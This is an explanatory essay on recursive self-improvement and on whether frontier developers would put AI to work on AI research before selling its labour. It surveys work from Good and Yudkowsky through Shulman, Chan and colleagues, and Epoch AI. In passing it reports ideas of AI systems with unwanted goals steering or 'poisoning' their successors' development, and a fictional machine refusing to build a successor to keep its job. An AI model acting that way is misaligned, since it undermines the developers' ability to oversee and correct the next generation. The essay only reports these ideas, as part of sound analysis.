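# Would developers use AI to improve AI first? Recursive self-improvement and the order in which advanced AI is put to use

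## What it means for an AI to improve itself, and what "first" means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI systems. In the strict sense, no human takes part. The idea goes back to the first years of computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and a 1959 text in which the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism. The idea is now a practical matter for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They already use their models in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems.

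A developer with a capable new model can sell the model's work to customers, apply it to medicine or weapons, or use it to build the next model. Some people expect developers to build the next model first, because a better AI would be better at everything else. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as an AI improving itself and on what "first" means, and people use both terms loosely.

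### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences in the original, and the steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
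4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 has a gap. A machine that surpasses every human engineer can produce better designs than they can, but it doesn't follow that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain of generations, each of which creates a more intelligent one. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) explains that, to keep the chain going, Chalmers must also assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. This is an assumption about how much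 progress each round of research yields, and people can dispute it with data.

Good's argument has two other limits that matter for the question of order. It starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, so it does not cover the years in which AI can do some of the research and people do the rest. Good also moves from what the machine could do to what would happen, and says little about who would set it to work on its successor. He did mention a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He thought this was not a great obstacle, since the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment".

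Good came closer to the question of order in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he guessed that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the cost, and he thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. This is an early form of the view that a human-level machine is valuable mainly for the more intelligent machines that would follow it.

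### Seed AI

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea a more specific form. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the prospect of machines smarter than people. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Its programmers would start with primitive parts that already worked together as a mind, then let whatever intelligence the AI had help build the rest. The version that spread was simpler. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that improves itself by "recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention".

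Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement to explain what would be new about an AI improving itself. Human culture improves itself only weakly. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work stay much the same from one century to the next. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the thing that makes the improvements. Yampolskiy gives an example of a program that rewrites itself without gaining any new abilities. The program makes other programs run faster, and it is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the next 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

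Yudkowsky's 2002 text is more cautious than the popular version of the idea. He expected human programmers to dominate the early stages of development entirely, and he warned that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

### From source code to weights

The seed AI picture assumes that a program's intelligence is in code that a clever enough reader could follow and revise. That assumption came easily to people who believed, as the Singularity Institute did, that AI was "primarily a software problem" awaiting new insight, but it fits today's models poorly. The code that runs a large language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities are mostly in its weights, which are numbers set during training. *Understanding AI*, an introductory guide, likens the weights to knobs and training to a loop that turns each knob slightly on every pass.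 One version of the Llama model has 70 billion of them. Nobody wrote these numbers, and nobody can read most of them the way a programmer reads a program, so a model that opened its own file would find very little it could rewrite by hand.

What it can do is the work that people do when they want a better model. In practice, then, "improving its own code" now means AI R&D, which includes at least five kinds of work:

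- Training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account from June 2026 of how the company uses its model Claude, describes a test that Anthropic gives every new version. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks.
- Data. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. An employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, the simulated tasks on which future models practise. He could not have made nearly so many by himself.
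- Experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.
- Chip-level programs. These are the small routines, called kernels, that tell a chip how to carry out a basic operation such as multiplying two grids of numbers. An AI might rewrite one so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory, which saves the time of fetching them again.
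- Agent software. This is the program around the model that lets it run commands, see the results and carry on. Toner and colleagues mention that models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, and that some experts blamed the tools and not the models. If those experts are right, an AI that wrote better tools would make the model more capable without a change to a single weight.

Some people who held the older view noticed the mismatch but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement says that neural networks, which nobody had designed to improve themselves, "would have a harder time self-improving" than seed AIs. That still looks correct if self-improvement means editing oneself line by line, but the entry did not account for a network that learns to do machine-learning research. Good's version has held up better. He expected the first ultraintelligent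 machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his argument concerns the design of machines in general, so it does not depend on source code.

The word "self" is also used loosely now. When Claude helps build the next Claude, it produces a better model but stays the same itself. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" is, and it may be more accurate to say that the system is trying to create a different and better system. This matters little for the question of what developers do first, because the model produced in one round still does the work of the next, which is enough to make a loop.

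### The software loop and the hardware loop

How soon developers can use the improvement from one round in the next depends on what has improved. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates software advances from hardware advances. Software covers algorithms, data, code and the way a company runs its research. Hardware means more or better compute, the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. A developer can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately. But if an AI designs a better chip, manufacturing it and building a data centre around it typically takes years.

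For this reason, Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less without better hardware. Whether each round of software improvement comes faster than the last depends on the returns to research effort, which researchers write as r.

Some software improvements take effect "almost immediately", but others take longer. A faster kernel or a better agent program can go into use the same day. A better training method has its full effect only when the developer trains a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues put the length of a large training run at three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but the training that produces the weights is still a slow part of the software loop.

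A company can also buy more hardware. Yudkowsky remarked in 2002 that an AI project with an impressive result might attract enough funding to give its AI hundreds of times as much computing power. Yampolskiy does not count this as recursion, because an AI whose owner buys more of the same memory has become bigger but no better at improving itself, unlike an AI that engineers a faster kind of memory. By this standard, a company that sells its model's work and spends the income on chips may get a much better next model without recursion, because AI did not do the research.

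### Degrees of automation

There are many steps between a programmer using a chatbot and a laboratory with no people in it. Anthropic describes its own history as a series of stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote their code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. By mid-2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and does not date, models themselves build and train models. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

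Toner and colleagues instead sort the work by difficulty. They rank software and hardware engineering as the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them. The hardest is strategy and leadership, which means deciding what the research should be about. They point out that full automation requires AI to do this hardest work, and that there may be little evidence of progress on it until shortly before full automation arrives, which would leave little advance warning.

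Yudkowsky's stages from 2002 are based instead on who is responsible for the progress. At first the AI makes no noticeable difference to what a programmer can do. Later it improves a few components. Then it does a significant part of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all of the overall progress. After that, AI and programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. In Anthropic's account of mid-2026, Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals, which sounds most like the stage at which programmers still supply the creativity.

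Yampolskiy calls improvement by a mixed team of humans and AI "indirect", and doubts that it is really self-improvement while the team's human scientists stay the same. A stricter definition, under which no humans remain in the research, has a clear end point, but a developer could hand most of its research to AI and speed it up greatly without ever meeting that definition.

### The developer's decision and the AI's

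"Would an AI improve itself first?" can be a question about a company's choices or an AI's. In Anthropic's speed test, the company chose the goal and the checks, and Claude chose the changes to the code. Claude didn't need to want to become more capable to do this.

The other question, whether an AI would pursue its own improvement unasked, has an older literature. The Alignment Forum's entry cites Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, who argued separately that a recursively self-improving AI would probably come to hold certain values because they are useful for almost any goal. Their argument is about the motives of machines, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI or Google will divide up its compute, and a company's plans are equally poor evidence of what its models would do if left alone.

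The two decisions can merge as automation proceeds, because a developer that lets AI choose the experiments also lets it partly decide what the next model will be like. Toner and colleagues mention that AI agents with unwanted goals could use an automated research process to pursue those goals, and Chan and colleagues write of such systems "poisoning" the development of their successors. Even then, the developer must first decide to automate the research.

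### Three senses of "first"

Even if the question is only about developers, a use of AI can come first in three ways. It is first in time if the developer begins it before the others. It is first in share of resources if it takes more compute, money and staff than any other use. It is first in strategic priority if the developer protects it when aims conflict, or pursues the other uses to support it.

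Each sense needs different evidence. On timing, Toner and colleagues report that developers often use new models in their own research before the public can use them. On priority, companies have declared aims, such as OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but what a company gives up to reach an aim is stronger evidence than the aim itself. Shares are the hardest to establish. Chan and colleagues say that policymakers still need data on how companies divide their R&D spending among human staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.

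Spending on AI R&D counts as spending on recursive self-improvement only when AI does the research. A developer could put most of its chips into training a new model that people designed entirely, and that would not count. The boundary will blur wherever people and AI plan an experiment together.

Which use of AI came first can depend on whether "first" refers to time, share of resources or strategic priority. In a hypothetical example, a company finishes a model in January, and its researchers start using it that week to write training code and run experiments. Customers get access in April. Over the year, 70% of the company's compute goes to serving customers, 20% to training and experiments that people designed, and 10% to research that the model carries out. When a delivery of chips arrives late in September, the directors tighten the limits on customers' use but don't cut the model's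 research, because they want an automated researcher within two years and see sales as the way to pay for it. For this company, AI R&D came first in time and in strategic priority, while paid work came first in share of resources. If the directors had instead stopped the research to keep serving customers, paid work would have had strategic priority too, but AI R&D would still have come first in time.

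## The case that a developer would improve its AI first

Most people who expect AI R&D to come first argue that computing time spent on a better AI yields more than the same time spent on anything else, because the better AI then does all the later work. Some of them picture a company that keeps its best models to itself, and others picture one that sells widely while its research gets whatever it needs.

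### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky debated the argument at length with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened on 12 November by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It would continue until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

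This is about as pure a case of self-improvement first as anyone has described. Hanson meant it as a challenge to say what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and he thought farming set too low a standard. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because a company that believed in its own tool wouldn't act that way.

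Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools for building better tools, showed the public its first mouse in 1968, and lost most of its funding a few years later. Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

He explained the effect with bonds. In *Hard Takeoff*, his post of 2 December 2008, an investor who holds a bond and spends the interest receives a total that grows linearly (y = mt), while one who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets exponential growth (dy/dt = my). In another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an investor starts with $100,000 at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the holding grows at 4% a year. After 50 years it reaches about $740,000, compared with $1.2 million if all the interest is reinvested. The computing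 time a developer gives to customers corresponds to the interest the investor spends, and over a long period diverting even a fifth leaves a much smaller total.

But a bond pays the same rate on every further dollar, and there is no guarantee that research will. Yudkowsky did not believe that any mathematics could predict the course of a self-improving AI. He made a qualitative forecast that the process would either fizzle out or go far too fast for people to follow. He expected the real takeoff once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. When Hanson described him as expecting an AI to go from weak to world-dominating within a few weeks, Yudkowsky replied that a week is long enough for a 2 GHz processor to carry out 10<sup>15</sup> operations one after another.

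If the loop ran that fast, the question of order would mostly disappear, because no company could bring a product to market in the meantime. But Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the loop, also described a scenario in which paid work comes before the takeoff and triggers it. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagines an AI that is improving itself only slowly and then finds an application with practically unlimited demand. It could rent a huge amount of computing power, use half of it to pay the bills and put the rest into improving itself, which might turn slow progress into an explosion.

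### Returns on reinvestment

In most of these scenarios, the AI itself chooses to improve itself first, as it does in Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), which became a standard short survey of the subject. The paper lists the advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one: it can be copied, moved to faster hardware and edited. Like Bostrom and Omohundro, Muehlhauser and Salamon expected an advanced AI to seek whatever helps with almost any goal, including its own improvement. A company can apply the same reasoning to a machine it owns.

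Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better an AI gets when its own work goes into improving it. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round of fission, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

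For AI he sketched three cases. With k below 1, machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might be possible but would not be worth their cost, because the easy discoveries are gone. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single AI matters much. With k far above 1, the first system to pass the threshold improves itself vastly in a short time.

Yudkowsky wrote that a roughly rational agent compares the ways it could improve its position and invests where it expects the highest return. The expected return therefore determines which use of AI comes first. A developer that believes k is far above 1 should improve its AI first, and one that believes k is below 1 should sell what it has. Yudkowsky argued for the high case, but the reasoning about investment is the same in all three cases. He also thought the loop could begin early. In *New report*,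 an outline of the paper, he called Good's starting point of an "ultraintelligent" machine sufficient but far above what is necessary.

### Shulman's account

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate and later advised the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed account of the order in which AI would be put to use. In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he said that AIs end up "applied where the returns are highest", which at the start means AI software. He argued that software can be improved quickly because each improvement can go straight onto every GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that a company already has. Better chips, energy technology and robots come later, he said, because they have to be physically built.

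Shulman thought AI's help would start to matter when it raised researchers' output by 50% or 100%. By contrast, a fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive will not cause explosive growth, even at the company that makes it. In 2023 he estimated that software efficiency doubled about every eight months. He thought the larger gain from AI might cut that to four months, and that the next cut might be larger still.

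The AI that does this does not need to match a person at everything. A company could run a weak model thousands of times to do one person's work, or have it write more training problems than any staff could. He said the explosion is well under way by the time an AI equals people in every respect.

He expected developers to still have paying customers. Some AIs would make search engines more efficient or work as chatbots, and even the later "AI society" in a company's data centres would do ordinary jobs alongside internal research. He also expected companies to decide on each larger training run by the revenue it might bring. His claim about order is therefore about where additional effort does the most good, and a developer could act on it while still selling a great deal.

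By September 2026, a version of this argument had become respectable enough that Chan and colleagues, 22 authors including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that AI R&D "may well be automated before most other work". Their reasons were that the work is digital and has clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a competitive edge, and that AI companies know their own work and have the data on it. Adding the general usefulness of a better AI and the high price of researchers' time makes five arguments, which differ considerably in strength.

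### A better AI is better at every later use

A company that wants to develop a new drug can start now with its current model, or improve the model first and start later. Suppose the project would take the current model 24 months, and six months of AI R&D would make the model twice as fast. The company would then finish in 18 months if it improved the model first. In general, delaying a project of length T by d to improve the model finishes the project sooner if the new model is more than T/(T − d) times as fast, or 1.33 times in this example. For a given delay, longer projects need a smaller improvement to justify waiting.

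The same calculation applies to weapons research and any other work that consists mostly of thinking. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

The result changes if part of the project cannot be sped up. If 18 of the 24 months are clinical trials, the company that waits finishes after 27 months, three months later than if it had started right away. Chan and colleagues give a similar reason for doubting that even superhuman AI would speed up technology very much: experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. A company with enough compute can also start the trials while it improves the model.

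A more serious objection is that money and chips are also useful for nearly every goal, including AI R&D. If developers put first whatever helps with later goals, they would have just as much reason to start by earning money. The argument does show that a better AI is worth a lot to almost anyone who can wait for it, but a company with a payment due on its data centre may be unable to wait, however good the return.

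### AI research is digital and quick to measure

Shulman told Patel that computer science suits AI especially well, partly because an AI learning to program can write code, run it and see at once whether it passes the tests. An AI learning to drive has to practise in traffic, where it might kill someone. Shulman gave this difference as a reason why language models had already done more for programming than for robotics. A model can also make its own practice material by writing programming problems, with tests, and then trying to solve them. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress might have to wait for slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

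Patel objected that research is different from programming, because even a small training run to test a new kind of model might cost $10 million. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, but hoped that AIs could build up the skill on small networks and short mathematical problems and then generalise. It is not yet known whether this would work. Chan and colleagues point out that cheap experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. The benefit of a faster kernel is therefore quick to measure, but that of a new architecture is much less so.

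Another difficulty with this argument is that nearly everything that makes AI research easy to automate is also true of ordinary software engineering, which customers pay for. A model that learns to write and test code becomes a product and a research assistant at the same time. The argument is a good reason to expect AI R&D to be automated before nursing or construction, but it gives a developer hardly any reason to use the model for research before selling it to programmers.

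### Developers know this work best

A developer that wants to automate legal work needs documents it does not own, lawyers to judge the results, and clients who will trust the results. For its own research, it already has the equivalent data, judges, and users. It has records of which experiments people ran, how the code changed, and which ideas failed. It also employs people who can tell good work from bad and can start using an unfinished model without a contract. Chan and colleagues call the companies' data on their own workflows and expertise in them unmatched.

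Probably the best argument that AI improvement would come first in time is that a company can try a new model on its own problems with very little effort, and the trial also tests the model. But the company has the most data on routine work and the least on research taste, the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. A large laboratory has millions of code changes to learn from and only a handful of decisions about what its next big model should be. There are gaps even in lower-level work. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

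A developer's knowledge of AI research lowers the cost of automating that research but doesn't raise the return. A bakery knows baking best, but that alone wouldn't lead it to invest in better ovens before selling any bread.

### Researchers' hours are scarce and expensive

Shulman's rough estimate for Patel was that a single advanced GPU could do close to $10 million worth of work a year if it ran an AI as good as the best software engineers. Those engineers earn millions of dollars a year, and an AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as they do. Such a GPU cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2023.

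Chan and colleagues estimate how many such workers a developer could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (the word fragments that models process) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one working day, OpenAI could generate 20 million working days of research per day, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems have reached expert level and still cost about as much to run as today's.

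Multiplying the two figures would give too high a value. Top researchers are expensive because they are scarce, and the twenty-millionth would not be worth $10 million a year, especially if they were all waiting for the same chips to run their experiments.

Saving on salaries is also a weak motive by itself. If a developer paid 5,000 researchers $2 million each, its research payroll would be $10 billion a year, whereas Shulman put the world's wages at $50 to $70 trillion. A company that only wanted to replace expensive labour would find far more of it outside its own walls. A researcher's hour is so valuable to a developer because of the progress it brings, so the argument depends on how much faster research goes when those hours become cheap.

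Patel doubted that it would go much faster. He thought that a very small number of people, such as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, produced much of the progress, and that a coding assistant would do little for them. Shulman partly agreed. Researchers had told him that AI was not helping much with the work they knew best, though it saved them time on unfamiliar code. But he thought that a lot of progress came from engineering and experiment, and that a company would do some kinds of work on an enormous scale once they were cheap, such as writing a billion training problems, which Sutskever would never have done himself.

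### A rival that starts earlier may pull away

If progress accelerates, a company that stays six months behind its competitor faces a growing gap in software. At Shulman's 2023 figure of one doubling every eight months, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.7. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead amounts to a factor of 8, and at one month a factor of 64. A company that expects this has a reason to start using AI to improve AI early, even if selling its AI would be more profitable this year.

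How far the leader gets ahead depends on much besides speed. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that affect the gap between the best firm and the rest. Leaked information and shared standards narrow it, for example, and it widens when earlier wins help a firm win again. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity, which he considered a major factor.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a contest affects the competitors' behaviour. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of precautions. A team values its own safe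 victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad to it as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. It depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose s = μ/(ne), or full precautions if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions.
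- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), again up to 1. A weak team cuts its precautions most, because risk is the only way it can win.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader can afford precautions equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

With capabilities between 0 and 2 and maximum enmity, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

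| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra rivals make things worse in every column. So does knowledge, which surprised the authors, since openness between competitors usually sounds like a safety measure. (With less enmity and a smaller range of skill, the last two columns can change places, but the first stays the safest.)

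The model assumes that AI companies race, although it is often taken to show that they have to. Every team is already building the AI, the first to finish wins the prize, and each team chooses only how careful to be. The model leaves out customers, investors, and successive AI models that each help build the next, and its teams can't merge or agree to slow down. Shulman himself told Patel that one AI research effort with twice the computing power would be worth much more than two separate efforts, so he expected companies to team up, probably with governments involved.

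A company with a rival has good reason to hurry, but hurrying may well include earning more, because revenue buys chips and a company that stopped selling might lose the race for lack of them. If s covered anything that slows a team down, including time spent on products, the model would imply that rivals neglect their customers as the race tightens. That reading fails because nothing a team gives up in the model would have helped it win, whereas product revenue can.

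### The arguments combined in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is the best-known story in which a company acts on this reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published it with Alexander and other colleagues in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 that is good at many things, especially AI research. OpenBrain wants to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company, DeepCent, and it can go faster the more of its own research it automates. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help.

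OpenBrain also sells its models. It releases Agent-1 after its rivals' public models have caught up with its previous one, and a much cheaper version, Agent-1-mini, in late 2026. It keeps Agent-2, which roughly triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, inside the company. It also uses Agent-3 for research first, and the public gets only a smaller version, in July. So OpenBrain's strongest models do research while customers mostly get cheaper or older ones, and the timing of releases depends largely on competition. Of the three senses of "first", AI R&D comes first in time and in strategic priority, while the products keep the company ahead in the market.

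The story shows that the five arguments fit together in one company's plans, but it is not evidence that real directors would choose as OpenBrain's do, because its writers chose OpenBrain's preferences. In the story, AI also speeds up research considerably in the early stages of the loop, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, now expects a smaller effect. Mainly for that reason, its December 2025 forecasting model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April model had. OpenBrain's priorities could still make sense with a later date. But if a half-automated laboratory is only slightly faster than an ordinary one, a developer that keeps its best model from customers until coding is fully automated gives up more than OpenBrain did and gains less.

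## The case that ordinary paid work comes first

A developer that keeps its best model for research gives up what customers would have paid for that model's work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this is a lot to give up, because they expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work. They made this case in April 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They were arguing against the heads of the leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all given scientific research a central place in what AI would do for people.

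Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI that automated all R&D and did nothing else would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they dispute that R&D would be the best use of such an AI. They expect more from broad automation, the use of AI for ordinary work across the economy.

### Where growth has come from

Their first argument starts from American labour productivity (output per hour worked), which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening (more or better equipment per worker). Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 of those 0.8 points to R&D that private firms paid for. Publicly funded R&D receives less money, but Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate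 that it contributes about as much again. All R&D together therefore adds about 0.4 points a year, or a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Much of the rest comes from better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D, and the two contribute to growth in roughly the same ratio.

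Labour in general is a bigger target for automation than R&D. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is around 0.6, meaning that 10% more labour gives about 6% more output. Erdil and Barnett put the figure for R&D at roughly a fifth of that, and say the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that anyone who wants to produce the most value should automate whatever the economy pays the most for.

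They expect growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, because a much larger economy can reinvest its output. According to another Epoch AI article, many standard growth models also predict explosive growth once AI is in wide use, mainly because AI workers are much easier to add than human ones. So broad automation has its own feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's bond example, interest that the investor doesn't put back into bonds is gone, but when customers pay for an AI's work, the developer can spend the money on chips.

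These figures are hard to use for deciding what comes first, because they compare automating all labour with automating all R&D, whereas a developer with a limited number of chips has to decide where to put the next one. If R&D has a fifth of labour's effect on output and costs about a twentieth as much, then an extra dollar of research adds roughly four times as much output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. This is approximate, since R&D spending includes equipment and the gains take years to arrive. Erdil and Barnett also consider a higher estimate, which credits R&D with all growth in total factor productivity and gives it an elasticity of about 0.3. They point out that this is still only half of labour's, but per dollar it would make research about ten times as productive as ordinary work.

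Research is also a small field, and the advantage would shrink as more AI was used in it. Erdil and Barnett's numbers are therefore compatible with research getting the first chips and ordinary work getting most of the chips overall. They support the claim that paid work comes first in share of resources much better than the claim that it comes first in time.

Past returns to research may also be a poor guide to the returns once AI does the research. A human scientist takes nearly thirty years to raise and train, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and manages several hours of hard thinking a day. Growth from 1988 to 2022 reflects all those limits. Erdil and Barnett reply that people have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately AI coding tools, and that none of it led to explosive growth. They conclude that the remaining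 tasks limit overall progress, and they expect a shortage of compute for experiments to limit AI research in the same way. But the remaining tasks always included work that only human researchers could do, and the coding tools had only just become good when Erdil and Barnett wrote, so both sides can explain the same history.

Output can also understate a technology's value. A cure for cancer, for example, would be worth far more to people than its sales would add to GDP. Barnett has answered objections of this kind by narrowing his claim. He says that formal R&D is only one of several things that produce technological progress, not that progress matters less than other things. New technologies also need infrastructure, tools and a great deal of labour outside the laboratory. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) even say that medicine's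 biggest obstacle is the small size of the world economy.

### What one developer can keep

A company deciding how to use its chips cares about how much of the gain it can keep. With research, that share is often small. When a firm finds a better way of making something, rivals copy it, employees take the knowledge to their next jobs, and customers get lower prices. Erdil and Barnett argue that most of the value of R&D goes to others through these spillovers, so firms have less reason to use AI for research than its value to society would suggest. If the AI processes invoices instead, the firm that pays for it gets most of the saving.

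This is a good argument about what customers will buy. It is weaker for a developer's own research, because a developer can use a better model itself before anyone outside knows how it works. Suppose a company has 100 racks of chips, and each earns $1 million a year from customers. It moves ten racks to research for a year, giving up $10 million in sales, and finds a way to serve 20% more customers on the same hardware. If demand is strong enough to fill the new capacity, the company then earns $120 million a year instead of $100 million and recovers the cost in six months. If rivals find the same method after three months and prices fall to match, the company has earned only $5 million from research that cost $10 million.

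For AI R&D, a lot depends on how quickly the knowledge spreads. A developer that can keep an advance to itself for a year has a strong motive to do the research, even if everyone else benefits later, but one whose rivals catch up within weeks would do better to put its AI to paid work, at least if it considers only sales. The example leaves out how the better model helps with the next round of research, which is the reason for wanting recursive self-improvement.

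National statistics can't supply any of these numbers. R&D explains a fifth of American productivity growth, but that figure is an average across an economy in which most firms do little research. It would be odd for a company whose product is the result of research to set its budget by that average.

### Whether AI could do research before other jobs

Even if research pays better, AI may be unable to do it first. People who expect AI to automate science before other work tend to think of research as mostly reasoning, which current models are good at. Erdil and Barnett checked this against a list of what medical scientists do, taken from O*NET, an American survey of occupations that ranks the tasks in each job by importance. These are the top five tasks, with their judgement of whether an AI could do each by abstract reasoning alone:

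| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handling toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, pesticides, microorganisms and so on | No |
| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Preparing and analysing organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardising doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |

Erdil and Barnett thought abstract reasoning was enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks on the full list. Five of those six were teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, conferring with health officials and advising doctors. Most of the other eight involve manual work, special equipment or long projects with other people. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and again much of the work needed more than reasoning. They infer that by the time an AI can do a researcher's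 whole job, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. Their examples of more common jobs are retail worker, estate agent and IT professional.

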